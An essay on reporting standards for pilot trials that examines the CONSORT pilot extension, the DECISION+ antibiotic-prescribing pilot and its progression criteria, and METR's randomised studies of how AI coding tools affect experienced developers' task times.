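# Reporting Pilot Evaluations of AI Systems: What the CONSORT Standard for Pilot Trials Offers and Where It Fails

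## What a clinical pilot study is for and what its reporting standard asks

A pilot study is a small study that researchers run to prepare for a larger one. In medicine, the larger study is usually a trial of a treatment. The team runs part of the planned trial on fewer patients to find out whether people agree to take part, whether staff can deliver the treatment and whether patients return completed questionnaires. Since 2016, medical researchers have had a written standard for reporting such studies, the CONSORT extension for randomised pilot and feasibility trials (the pilot extension for short). CONSORT, which stands for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a family of guidelines for published trial reports.

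People who evaluate AI systems also run pilots. They try out a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately attempt to make a system fail or break its rules, or they compare a few models on a small set of questions before building a larger one. Readers are tempted to read too much into small results from these pilots, as they are in medicine. The rules in the medical standard were written for reasons that come from clinical trials, so how much of the standard carries over depends on whether those reasons also apply to AI evaluations.

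### Randomisation, power and confidence intervals

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the new treatment and who receives the comparison, which may be a placebo, an older treatment or ordinary care. If doctors decided instead, they might give a new drug to the patients who looked strong enough for it, who might have recovered faster on any treatment. Because random allocation does not depend on a patient's prospects, it balances the groups in the long run on age, severity of illness and traits that nobody measured.

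When a study's groups are small, chance alone can make their composition very different. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), the article that sets out the pilot extension, reprints a table from a pilot with three groups of ten people with multiple sclerosis. One group had ten women and no men, and another had five of each.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 65%, and the researchers use the usual 5% significance threshold, under which a useless drug would appear to make a difference one time in twenty. With 170 patients in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 20 in each group, the chance falls to about 16%, so roughly five out of six such trials would find "no significant difference" for a drug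 that works. The sixth would overstate the drug's benefit, because groups of 20 reach significance only when the observed gap reaches about 30 percentage points, twice the real one.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In an early study of a bioabsorbable coronary stent, the procedure succeeded in all 30 patients. Eldridge and colleagues give the 95% interval for the success rate, by Wilson's method, as 88.65% to 100%, so a true failure rate of about one in nine is still plausible. When all *n* attempts succeed, the lower end of Wilson's interval is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), which here is 30 / 33.84, or 0.8865.

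A reporting guideline lists the facts that authors should put in a paper so that readers can judge the study. The CONSORT group published its first in 1996 and revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. It consists of a checklist and a diagram that tracks participants from enrolment to analysis. It does not grade trials, so a poor trial can satisfy every item if its authors describe it candidly. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot prove that endorsement improves reporting.

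### Can it be done, should it be done, and how

Eldridge and colleagues define a feasibility study as a study of whether a future trial can be done, whether it should be done and, if so, how. A pilot study is a feasibility study in which the researchers conduct the future trial, or part of it, on a smaller scale. Interviewing nurses about whether they would accept random allocation on their ward is a feasibility study but not a pilot, because the researchers have not run any part of the trial. A team that randomises forty patients to the planned treatments and follows them for three months has run a pilot. Clinical texts call the larger study the "definitive" trial, meaning one with enough power to settle whether the treatment works. "Main study" is plainer and also fits work outside medicine.

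An external pilot is a separate study whose data are not included in the main study, while an internal pilot is the first phase of the main study, so its data are included.

A pilot trial of nutritional support for malnourished care home residents had five primary objectives. These were to find out how many homes would accept the invitation, whether the eligibility criteria were too open or too strict, how many homes and residents would remain at three and six months, whether residents and staff would keep to the programme, and whether the planned outcome measures were acceptable. These are feasibility outcomes, which measure whether a study can be run. The residents' physical condition appeared only in the secondary objectives, which covered completion rates, missing data, variances and estimates with intervals, largely to help design the main trial.

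### How the pilot extension came about

*Methods and processes for development of a CONSORT extension* (Thabane, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) describes the problems in the literature that prompted the extension. Few pilots seemed to be published. Those that were went by many different names, and only a small percentage were described as preparation for a larger trial. Many had unclear objectives or the same objective as the main trial, even though only a large study could answer that question. The papers also tended to follow the format of a main trial report. Many journals had no policy on pilot papers, and there was no agreed definition of "pilot" or "feasibility".

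The project grew out of a workshop in Bristol in June 2011. At first the team treated pilot studies and feasibility studies as separate, following the definitions of the UK's National Institute for Health Research, and drafted a checklist for each. It then found that no pair of mutually exclusive definitions fitted the way researchers used the words, so it made pilots a subset of feasibility studies and wrote a single checklist for the randomised ones. The extension lets authors keep whichever word they prefer.

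To settle the content, the team ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire in rounds and review the earlier answers before responding again. Of 120 people, 93 answered the first round, rating each item from 1 to 9 for appropriateness, and 79 of those answered the second. The team asked only for further comments on items that at least 70% had rated 8 or 9. For each remaining item, respondents chose to keep or discard it, or said they were unsure or had no opinion. Experts reviewed the revised list at a two-day meeting in Oxford in October 2014, and in early 2016 independent researchers tried it out while writing up their own pilots. This process yields informed agreement among trialists, statisticians, funders and editors about what a reader needs, but it does not test whether any given item leads to better main trials.

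### What authors have to report

The pilot extension has 26 items, several with sub-items, laid out in a column beside the CONSORT 2010 wording. Where the extension's column is blank, the CONSORT 2010 wording applies unchanged. Many of the changes do little more than insert the word "pilot", but seven are more substantial.

| Item | In an ordinary trial (CONSORT 2010) | In a pilot trial |
|---|---|---|
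| 2b, objectives | Objectives or hypotheses | Objectives or research questions of the pilot |
| 6a, outcomes | Primary and secondary outcomes, fully defined in advance | A measurement, defined in advance, for each of the pilot's objectives |
| 7a, sample size | How the team determined the sample size | A rationale for the number of participants |
| 12a, analysis | Statistical methods for comparing the groups | Methods for each objective, qualitative or quantitative |
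| 13a, participant flow | Numbers randomised, treated and analysed for the primary outcome | Numbers approached or screened, randomised, treated and assessed for each objective |
| 17a, results | Each group's result, with the effect size and its precision | A result for each objective, with the uncertainty of any estimate |
| 20, limitations | Bias, imprecision and multiple analyses | Bias and the uncertainty about feasibility that remains |

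A pilot report is organized around a list of objectives rather than a primary outcome, as an ordinary report would be. The authors state what they were unsure of, choose a measurement for each uncertainty and report the results. The future trial's outcome may well appear in the pilot, but it serves a different purpose there. If the main study will use a quality-of-life questionnaire, for example, the share of patients who completed it may be a much more useful pilot result than the average score.

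A pilot's sample size should likewise follow from its feasibility objectives, not from the power calculation used in an ordinary trial. Ideally, it depends on how precisely the team wants to estimate a rate such as recruitment or dropout, though published rules of thumb differ. Eldridge and colleagues criticize weak justifications fairly mildly. They give the example of a lung-disease pilot whose team aimed for 120 participants because they felt this would be enough to learn about the practicalities, and remark that readers and funders deserve grounds "beyond a feeling".

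Item 13a moves the start of the participant count back to the people the team approached. In one British pilot of blood-pressure treatment in people with depression, thirteen people consented, twelve failed screening, and the trial recruited one participant. General practices had become better at managing hypertension, so few eligible patients were left. A count that began at randomisation would have shown one participant without explaining why there were no others.

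Five items in the checklist are new. Under item 4c, authors describe how they identified participants and obtained consent, since a recruitment method that works at one enthusiastic hospital may not work at thirty. Under 6c, they give their progression criteria, the rules they set beforehand for deciding whether to go on, change the design or stop. This item is marked "if applicable", so authors who set no criteria can skip it. Eldridge and colleagues are firmer in the principles they print before the checklist, where they say that a pilot's design needs a built-in decision process. They also warn against hard cut-offs, because a small pilot can miss a threshold by chance, and they note the growing use of a traffic-light scheme with a middle zone for trials that would be feasible with changes.

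Item 19a covers unintended consequences that don't harm participants but could undermine the main study. The example comes from a British trial of treatments for back pain. The researchers randomised whole medical practices to an "active" or a "traditional" approach and let the practices recruit patients afterwards. The active practices recruited 165 people and the traditional ones 66. Patients in the active practices also had milder pain, were less depressed and more often worked full time, so any later comparison would have been between two different populations. A recruitment target alone would not have revealed this problem. The researchers stopped randomising by practice in the main study.

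The last two additions are items 22a and 26. Under 22a, authors state whether the main study will go ahead unchanged, go ahead with named changes, or not go ahead. Under 26, they confirm ethical approval and give the reference number. Eldridge and colleagues added item 26 because pilots need the same ethical framework as any other research, and because a restriction an ethics committee places on the pilot will probably affect the main study too.

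Researchers may change a pilot's methods midway if they document the change and the reason. In a pilot on hip fractures, the team compared fast surgery with standard care and required medical clearance before randomisation. After eleven patients, the team noticed that people in the standard group were also getting early operations, because clearance had already put them on the surgical list. The team moved randomisation to the moment of diagnosis, which improved the design of the planned trial.

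The CONSORT standard for pilot trials marks two items of CONSORT 2010 "not applicable". One is item 12b, which covers methods for additional analyses, such as comparisons within subgroups or adjustments for differences between the groups at the start. Those analyses refine an estimate of the treatment effect, and a pilot is not meant to estimate that effect. However, item 18 still allows other analyses that could inform the main study. Eldridge and colleagues illustrate that item with a pilot on incontinence after stroke, which used unplanned analyses of small numbers to decide which patients the full trial should include.

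The other is 17b, which recommends that authors report yes-or-no outcomes in both absolute and relative terms. A treatment that cuts a risk from 2% to 1% reduces it by half in relative terms and by one percentage point in absolute terms, and a doctor needs both figures to judge the treatment's value. A pilot is not a sound basis for that judgement, because its estimates are imprecise and its participants may not resemble the patients in the main study.

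### The limit on inference

The best-known rule about pilots is that they should not be used to decide whether a treatment works. None of the pilot extension's 26 items is devoted to this rule or requires every report to say that the study cannot show effectiveness, so a report could satisfy the whole checklist without saying so. Readers have to piece the rule together from the extension's opening principles and its explanations of several items.

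The principles, in a box near the start of the article, advise against formal hypothesis tests of effectiveness because a pilot has another aim and will usually lack the statistical power. The explanation of item 2b advises against making such a test an objective. The explanation of item 12a says that authors who estimate an effect on patients would typically report it with a 95% confidence interval and without a P value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equal). Under item 17a, authors need not report differences between the groups if their objectives do not call for them. Under item 17b, Eldridge and colleagues warn against drawing clinical conclusions from a pilot's effect sizes, but they allow the outcome data to be used to calculate the main study's sample size.

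Under the CONSORT standard for pilot trials, authors should leave out underpowered tests. If they run them anyway, they should treat the tests as secondary and include a caveat in the discussion, according to the explanation of item 2b. The explanation of item 20 repeats that they should always point out the limitation.

A pilot on two cardiology wards in Leeds shows why intervals are preferable. It tested an individual assessment meant to steer patients towards healthier habits. After three months, 75% of patients given the individual assessment had begun some change, against 68% of those given the usual one. The odds ratio, which equals 1 when there is no difference, was 1.38, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with an assessment that nearly halves the odds of change and with one that more than triples them, whereas the percentages alone would have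 suggested a modest benefit.

The text does permit one kind of test. A pilot may assess *potential* effectiveness on a surrogate outcome, an intermediate measure such as blood oxygen level, which matters less to a patient than survival but should be associated with it. The trial must have adequate power for that test, and the authors must say clearly that they are assessing potential effectiveness. In an example from Eldridge and colleagues, researchers studied a way of adjusting mechanical ventilation in patients with acute lung injury. They chose a cautious sample size because they did not know how much the surrogate varied, and they planned an interim analysis after 60 patients with a stricter significance threshold of 0.02. Most small studies get much less planning, and Eldridge and colleagues call the objective rare in pilots. The limit on inference therefore applies to claims that a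 study lacks the power to support, and does not forbid every comparison.

Item 19, which the extension keeps unchanged, requires authors to report important harms in each group, whatever the size of the study. In a Manchester pilot with people who had harmed themselves, 34.4% of the intervention group did so again within twelve months, against 12.5% of the group with usual treatment. The odds ratio was 3.67, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 13.1. The intervention group had started out at higher risk, with more previous self-harm and psychiatric treatment, but adjusting for such factors did not remove the difference. The researchers could not tell whether the intervention, chance or something about the setting was responsible, and they proposed to randomise within risk groups in the main trial. Ignoring the figure because the study was small would have been reckless, but the data were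 not enough to conclude that the intervention causes self-harm.

One of the extension's own examples fits poorly with its advice. To illustrate item 22a, Eldridge and colleagues quote a pilot of a programme to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Hospitals with the programme treated 63% of patients appropriately, compared with 67% in the other hospitals. The investigators cited both this result and their trouble getting printed order forms into patients' charts when they concluded that the programme needed major revision before wider use. The trouble with the forms is a feasibility finding and would have justified a redesign by itself. But the percentages compare effectiveness in a pilot, and they seem to have influenced the conclusion too, since even careful readers find such numbers hard to disregard once they are reported.

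### Studies outside its scope, and authors who do not follow it

The pilot extension formally covers only randomised studies that prepare for a main randomised trial. It excludes internal pilots, non-randomised pilots, and phase II and "proof of concept" trials, which are small trials that drug sponsors use to decide whether to continue development. These drug trials concentrate on safety and early signs of efficacy, which usually matter less in a pilot. Eldridge and colleagues say that much of their advice might apply to all of the excluded studies or could be adapted, but they do not specify which items. Thabane and colleagues left guidance for non-randomised pilots to future work. A comparison that gives several AI models the same questions is also outside the formal scope because it allocates nothing at random.

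Reviewers have also applied the checklist to non-randomised studies, although it was written for randomised trials. *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements*, a survey of 147 pilot and feasibility studies in hip and knee replacement, scored each study on the items that applied to it. The average was 55% overall, 62.5% for randomised studies and 50.7% for the others. Only 17 of the 147 studies reported more than three quarters of their applicable items. The gap between randomised and non-randomised studies is smaller than one might expect, which is some evidence that many items make sense without randomisation. The evidence is weak because the scores leave out the items that did not apply.

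Reporting may be worse than average for the items specific to pilots. *The reporting of pilot and feasibility studies* covers 111 trials published in leading dental journals from 2017 to 2020, after the extension had come out. Only about half (51.4%) indicated any aim of assessing feasibility, and none reported progression criteria. About 53% reported hypothesis tests without cautioning readers about how far the results would generalise. Although 83% stated that a future trial was needed, only 9% stated an intention to run one. A pilot is hard to describe as preparation if its authors do not plan the larger trial they call for. Dentistry may be worse than other fields, but the extension was meant to correct these habits.

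### CONSORT 2025 and the missing update

In April 2025 Hopewell and colleagues replaced the parent guideline, CONSORT 2010, with a list of 30 items, after a Delphi survey that began with 317 participants and an online meeting of 30 experts. They added seven items, revised three and deleted the item on generalisability, which they merged into the one on limitations. A new section on open science brings together trial registration, access to the protocol and statistical analysis plan, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest. Other additions concern patient and public involvement, the eligibility of sites and staff, how the team assessed harms and handled missing data, and how staff actually delivered the treatment.

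Hopewell and colleagues write that nobody should use CONSORT 2010 any longer. They say they will work with the leaders of its extensions to update them, and that authors should keep using the existing extensions until then. This is odd for pilot trials, because the pilot extension includes the 2010 checklist as its left-hand column.

The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*, a public register whose newest entry dates from August 2026, lists no update of the pilot extension. It does list updates of the extensions for non-inferiority trials (which test whether a treatment is no worse than another) and pragmatic trials (which test treatments under everyday conditions). A revision of the pilot extension may still be under way, since groups can start work without registering.

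Until one appears, the author of a pilot has to read two lists together. Most of the pilot items have an obvious counterpart in the new numbering: objectives have moved from 2b to 7, sample size from 7a to 16a, the main results from 17a to 26 and limitations from 20 to 30. Progression criteria and the separate item on ethical approval have no counterpart. An author who follows only the pilot extension will find no item on sharing data or analysis code, declaring conflicts of interest or saying where readers can find the statistical analysis plan.

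## The DECISION+ pilot: a clinical study that missed its own target

Eldridge and colleagues illustrate the item on progression criteria with a Canadian pilot called DECISION+. Its investigators set four numerical thresholds in advance, missed two and went on to the main trial.

DECISION+ was a training programme for family physicians in Quebec, aimed at the overuse of antibiotics for colds, sore throats and similar infections. In the pilot's protocol, *Does training family physicians in shared decision making promote optimal use*, Légaré, Labrecque and colleagues (2007) estimated that North American doctors use antibiotics in 63% to 67% of acute respiratory infections, although most of these are viral. The programme taught shared decision making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together after discussing the evidence and what matters to the patient. Physicians attended three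 workshops of three hours each over four to six months, and received reminders and feedback. The team randomised whole practices. Participating physicians in some practices took the training straight away, while those in the others waited and served as the comparison group.

### Four thresholds, two of them missed

In the protocol, Légaré and colleagues wrote that the main trial "will be considered feasible if" the pilot met four conditions. Just over three years later, LeBlanc, Légaré and colleagues (2011) reported the results for each condition in *Feasibility of a randomised trial of a continuing medical education program*.

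| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted practices that joined | 50% or more | 5 of 21 (24%) | 11% to 45% |
| Recruited physicians who attended all three workshops | 70% or more | 18 of 39 (46%) | 32% to 61% |
| Physicians' mean satisfaction with the workshops | 65% or more | 94% | – |
| Missing data in each completed questionnaire | under 10% | under 8% | – |

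The protocol specified 95% intervals for the feasibility measures, but LeBlanc and colleagues reported the rates without them. The intervals in the table come from applying Wilson's method to the counts. For a proportion *p* out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is centred on (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) and extends *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) to either side. For 5 of 21, that gives 27.9% plus or minus 17.2 percentage points, or 10.6% to 45.1%.

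The interval excludes 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall. If each practice had been as likely to join as to refuse, five or fewer of the 21 would join in about one pilot in 75. The interval for attendance also excludes its target of 70%. That interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because the 39 physicians worked in only five practices and colleagues tend to behave alike, but the observed 46% is far below the target.

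Fewer than half of the 39 participating physicians attended all three workshops, so the pilot missed its 70% attendance threshold. A hurried reader could conclude that it had met the threshold by mistaking the participation rate for attendance, since 39 of the 52 eligible physicians in the five practices (75%) agreed to take part.

The two thresholds the pilot met were less demanding than they look. Physicians who skipped a workshop presumably did not rate it, so the satisfaction score comes mostly from those who liked the programme enough to attend. The 10% limit on missing data applied only to completed questionnaires, so it did not count the three of 39 physicians who left the study or the six of the remaining 36 who never returned the final questionnaire.

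Some difficulties fell outside the criteria. The research team phoned practices 116 times to recruit five. The two principal investigators were meant to lead the workshops, but in the delayed-training group they led only one of nine together. One investigator led another alone, and collaborators helped run or took over the other seven. A main trial would have needed many more workshops, but no threshold covered the supply of trainers.

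The team probably committed to the 50% target in advance, even though the protocol was not published until November 2007, ten months after the study had begun and after the practices had given their answers. Criteria published so late would normally be suspect, but a team fitting its thresholds to the data would hardly have chosen one that it had just missed by half.

### Why the team went ahead

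LeBlanc and colleagues concluded that their results supported a large trial "even if not all predetermined standards for our criteria were always fully met". They argued that, in general, a missed criterion points to changes in the protocol and does not by itself make a trial unfeasible. They also gave specific reasons for each miss.

The team thought it had probably been too confident in aiming for 50% recruitment. Two recent studies of antibiotic use had recruited 56% and 37% of the groups they approached. Twelve practices had declined before the team could meet them, mainly because nine hours of workshops seemed too much for busy physicians or because the topic did not interest them at the time. Some practices were also reorganising. Of the eight that agreed to a meeting, four accepted immediately, which suggested to the team that explaining the study face to face helps.

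LeBlanc and colleagues wrote that attending three three-hour workshops had probably been too demanding. They cited a systematic review in which a median of 52% of health professionals took part in comparable training, and another study that put the ideal length at about six hours. They judged participation acceptable because 69% of the physicians had attended at least two workshops, or six hours.

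Some of this reasoning is sound. A missed criterion is a good reason to amend a study when the pilot shows why it was missed and the amendment addresses that cause. The workshops are a clear example. Practices that refused complained about the nine hours, and attendance fell from 74% at the first workshop to 56% at the third, so the team proposed shorter, partly online training. *Barriers and facilitators to the dissemination of DECISION+*, the team's protocol for a follow-up study, describes plans to analyse research assistants' logbooks, transcripts of all 15 training sessions and new focus groups with physicians.

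Other parts of the argument change the standard instead of the study. The criterion was attendance at all three workshops, and the team replaced it after the fact with attendance at two. Even then, the figure was 69%, just below the original 70%. The comparison with other studies is also weak, because both recruitment rates that LeBlanc and colleagues cited were well above their own 24%. The practices that agreed to a meeting were presumably more interested, so their high acceptance rate is weak evidence that meetings would have persuaded the twelve that refused.

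The team could have made a better argument for going ahead. They gave no reason for the 50% figure in either the protocol or the results paper. A main trial needs enough practices, and the protocol mentions that Quebec had more than 130 of these groups. Suppose the main trial needed twelve. At a joining rate of 24%, the team would have had to approach about 50 practices, and at 11%, the bottom of the interval, about 113. That would have been slow and expensive, and the few practices that joined might have been unusual, but it was not obviously impossible. A threshold based on the number of practices needed would have been much lower than 50%, and the pilot might have met it.

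*Training family physicians and residents in family medicine in shared decision making* (Légaré, Labrecque and colleagues, 2011), the protocol for the main trial, moved the study from private practices to the twelve teaching units of a university department of family medicine. It also cut the training from nine hours to four, half of it online. The shorter training responded to the pilot's findings. The move to teaching units mostly avoided the recruitment problem, since the pilot had gathered no evidence on whether such units would join. The pilot had shown that the trial as first designed would struggle and that a different trial might work, which is weaker than showing that the trial was feasible.

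Légaré and colleagues soon dropped that distinction. In the abstract of the main trial's protocol, they wrote that the pilot had "demonstrated the feasibility" of a large trial, and they did not mention the missed thresholds. They also wrote that the training had reduced the share of patients who decided to use antibiotics immediately, which is the kind of claim that the limit on inference is meant to prevent. The share was 33% with the training and 49% without it, but the relative risk of 0.69 had a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.03, so the result was compatible with no effect.

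An ethics committee approved the main trial in June 2010, seven months before the pilot's feasibility results appeared in a journal. Publication is often slow, and the investigators knew their results long before readers did. Still, by the time LeBlanc and colleagues argued in print that a large trial was feasible, people with an interest in running one had already decided to do so.

Nine of the twelve teaching units took part in the main trial, and 27% of patients in the training group decided to use antibiotics, against 52% in the comparison group. Only 103 of 162 physicians (64%) completed both parts of the shortened training, so the trial succeeded with a completion rate that would have missed a 70% threshold for full participation. This suggests that the 70% figure was stricter than the trial required, though it does not prove that the team weighed the pilot's results properly.

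### Stop, amend or go

Each of the four DECISION+ criteria was a single threshold, so every result either passed or failed. Near the threshold, chance largely decides the outcome. If 60% of all practices were willing to join, a pilot that approached 21 would still recruit fewer than half of them about one time in six.

A traffic-light rule uses two thresholds. The team goes ahead if the result is above the upper one (green), stops if it is below the lower one (red), and goes ahead if it can make suitable changes when the result is in between (amber). Rapolthy-Beck, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of standard occupational therapy versus early enhanced occupation-based therapy*, drew up such a rule for a pilot with 30 patients in an Australian intensive care unit. They would proceed if they recruited all 30 within six months and change the protocol if it took six to twelve.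 If they could not recruit them in twelve months, they would not proceed unless they solved the problem. The thresholds for retention were 75% and 50% of patients.

One row of their table, on the acceptability of the outcome measures, cannot guide any decision because the entry is the same under "proceed", "proceed with changes" and "do not proceed": staff are able to administer 80% of the measures at each time point. This looks like a copying error in the published protocol, but the row would still count as a progression criterion on a checklist.

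If the DECISION+ team had used a traffic-light rule for recruitment, with green from 50% and red below 20%, the result of 24% would have been amber. The redesign that followed would then have been the planned response instead of an exception to the rule. But a second threshold would not have made the estimate from a small sample any more precise. The interval from 11% to 45% covers part of the red zone and most of the amber one, so the team could have ruled out "go" but could not have told "amend" from "stop".

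Eldridge and colleagues prefer to treat criteria as guidelines, both because of this kind of uncertainty and because a low rate may have a remedy. They note that only 24% of practices joined DECISION+ and accept that the miss could point to changes in the protocol. They add that someone should examine whether those changes are feasible, and that people independent of the trial team, such as a steering committee, could often help. They do not mention the missed attendance threshold, so readers who know DECISION+ only from the pilot extension will think it missed one criterion instead of two.

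Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) go further in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*. They suggest that in many external pilots red should signal a major problem that needs urgent attention and perhaps has no remedy, but that does not necessarily make the main trial unfeasible. This fits how researchers behave, but it lets a team carry on after any result, as long as it has a plan for improvement.

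Their advice on combining several criteria is more useful, because they ask the team to choose a method beforehand. The team can weigh all the criteria together, perhaps giving some more weight than others, or it can consider the trial unfeasible if any single criterion fails. Read literally, the DECISION+ protocol committed the team to the second method, since it required all four conditions. After seeing the results, the team used the first. Either method is defensible, but switching between them after seeing the data removes most of the protection that advance criteria offer.

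Mellor and colleagues also distinguish whether a team *can* run the main study from whether it *will*. A feasible trial may never happen because the money runs out or a better treatment becomes available. If a report gives only the final decision, readers can't tell whether it was based on feasibility or on something else.

### How pilots treat their criteria in practice

An unexplained figure like the 50% in DECISION+ is the norm in pilot trials. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 publications on external randomised pilots from 2018 and 2019, of which 123 were protocols and 37 reported results. Single thresholds were the most common format (83%), and 13% of the publications used traffic lights. Only 28% gave any rationale for their criteria, and 7.5% said who had set them.

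Of the 37 completed pilots, 30 (81%) reported that a main trial was feasible or that they intended to proceed, but only 17 (46%) had strictly met all their criteria. All 17 of those reported that a main trial was feasible, as did nine of the 13 that met some criteria and three of the four that met none. Missing a criterion made a positive conclusion less likely, but 12 of the 17 pilots that missed at least one still reached it.

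In fairness, 28 of the 30 teams intended to change their plans for the main trial, for instance the eligibility rules, the number of sites or the length of follow-up, and the other two did not say. Many of these changes may have been as sensible as the shorter workshops in Quebec, but the counts do not distinguish sensible changes from excuses.

It is also unclear how many of the criteria were set before the data came in. This matters because authors who already have the results can choose criteria that the pilot has met. For 22 of the 37 completed pilots, Mellor and colleagues found no progression criteria in the earlier protocol or trial registration, and for another four they found different ones. Only one of those four explained the change. Registry entries can be brief, so some criteria may have been set but not recorded. But for 35 publications, six of them reports of completed pilots,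 peer reviewers noted that the submitted manuscript contained no criteria, and criteria then appeared in the published version. Mellor and colleagues think it likely that authors wrote some of these in response to the reviewers.

These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because the review covered only papers that had criteria. Mellor and colleagues excluded 251 publications in which they could not identify explicit criteria, and 118 more that gave only a target for recruitment or sample size. Almost half of the papers they kept came from *Pilot and Feasibility Studies*, a journal that directs its authors to the pilot extension.

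Newer evidence from ordinary specialist journals shows worse reporting. *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements*, the 2026 survey of hip and knee replacement studies, found that 8 of 147 studies (5.4%), most of them not randomised, reported progression criteria. Completeness of reporting showed no clear trend between 2017 and 2023, and it was no better in journals that required a CONSORT checklist. Papers that mentioned a reporting guideline in their text reported about 23 percentage points more of the applicable items, though careful authors may be more likely to cite one. Only three of the 147 cited the pilot extension. The dental review had similar results and found no progression criteria at all.

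Criteria seem to have more force when people outside the research team are involved in setting or assessing them. In the 2021 review, Mellor and colleagues describe authors who refused a reviewer's request to alter their criteria because the steering committee and the ethics committee had already agreed to them. Few publications report such involvement. Only 35 of the 160 named who would assess the criteria, and 26 of those named an independent steering committee. Funders can also apply pressure. The UK's National Institute for Health Research expects applicants to describe a clear route from the pilot to the main study.

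The same weakness can arise in a pilot of an AI system. Suppose a company recruits outside testers for a red-teaming pilot and writes beforehand that it will expand the exercise if 70% of them finish all three sessions. Only 46% do. The company reports that 69% finished at least two, calls this acceptable and expands the exercise. Its report includes the criterion, the result and the decision, so a reviewer using the checklist would tick the item, even though the criterion had no effect on the decision. To judge whether the criterion could have affected it, a reader needs to know when and why the company chose 70%, what result would have made it stop, and whether anyone without a stake in the larger exercise took part in the decision. Item 6c covers only the prespecified criteria, so readers will have to look for the rest in a dated protocol, if the company published one.

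## METR's trials of AI coding tools: recruitment problems and the limits of a small result

The AI evaluations most similar to clinical trials randomly assign people or tasks to one of two conditions, with AI or without it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has run two such trials with software developers. The 2025 trial gave a clear estimate from a small sample. In the follow-up, a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR decided it could not trust the resulting estimate.

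### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Where AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

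Because METR randomised tasks and not people, each developer worked under both conditions, so a fast developer could not tilt the comparison just by landing in one group. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a plain average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

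log *T* = *α* + *β*·*AI* + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the remaining error. The proportional change in time is exp(*β*) − 1, which came to 19% more time with AI. METR (2026) gives the interval as 2% to 39%.

Developers and experts had generally expected the opposite. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

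Becker and colleagues cautioned against several conclusions that their evidence does not support. They did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other kinds of work. They also did not show that future systems, or better use of existing ones, would fail to help the developers they studied. They thought the slowdown came partly from the setting, since people who know a huge codebase very well have less to gain from an assistant that lacks that knowledge.

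The interval also describes these 16 developers better than it describes developers in general. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks, to account for chance in who took part, the interval became somewhat wider. Its lower end is 2%, so it would not have to widen much to reach zero.

The instructions to participants refer to "this pilot study" and welcome developers to the "METR Human Uplift Pilot", but the word "pilot" appears in neither the paper's title nor its abstract. It may have meant only a first attempt, as it does for many medical researchers. Still, the public received a finding about productivity from a study that participants had been told was a pilot.

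Many readers took METR's result as a general finding. METR's summary, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, specified experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, but it ended with the words "AI makes them slower". A later blog post, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, describes a study in which developers who used AI were 20% slower than those who did not. That description omits the setting and misstates the design, which had no separate group of developers who did not use AI.

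### The follow-up and the tasks that never entered it

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten developers from the 2025 trial returned, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. It cut the pay to $50 an hour and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
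| 2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Chance does not easily explain the change from 19% more time to 18% less, even though the two intervals overlap. The ratio of the two results (0.82 / 1.19) is 0.69, with an interval from about 0.50 to 0.95 if the original intervals are 95% intervals from independent samples. But the ten developers who returned may have differed from the six who did not, and they were working on different tasks for lower pay. The figures alone are therefore not enough to tell how much of the change came from the tools.

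METR published these estimates in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable. More developers than before had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they had held back tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison only among the tasks that developers submit to the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds those four, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Adding more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

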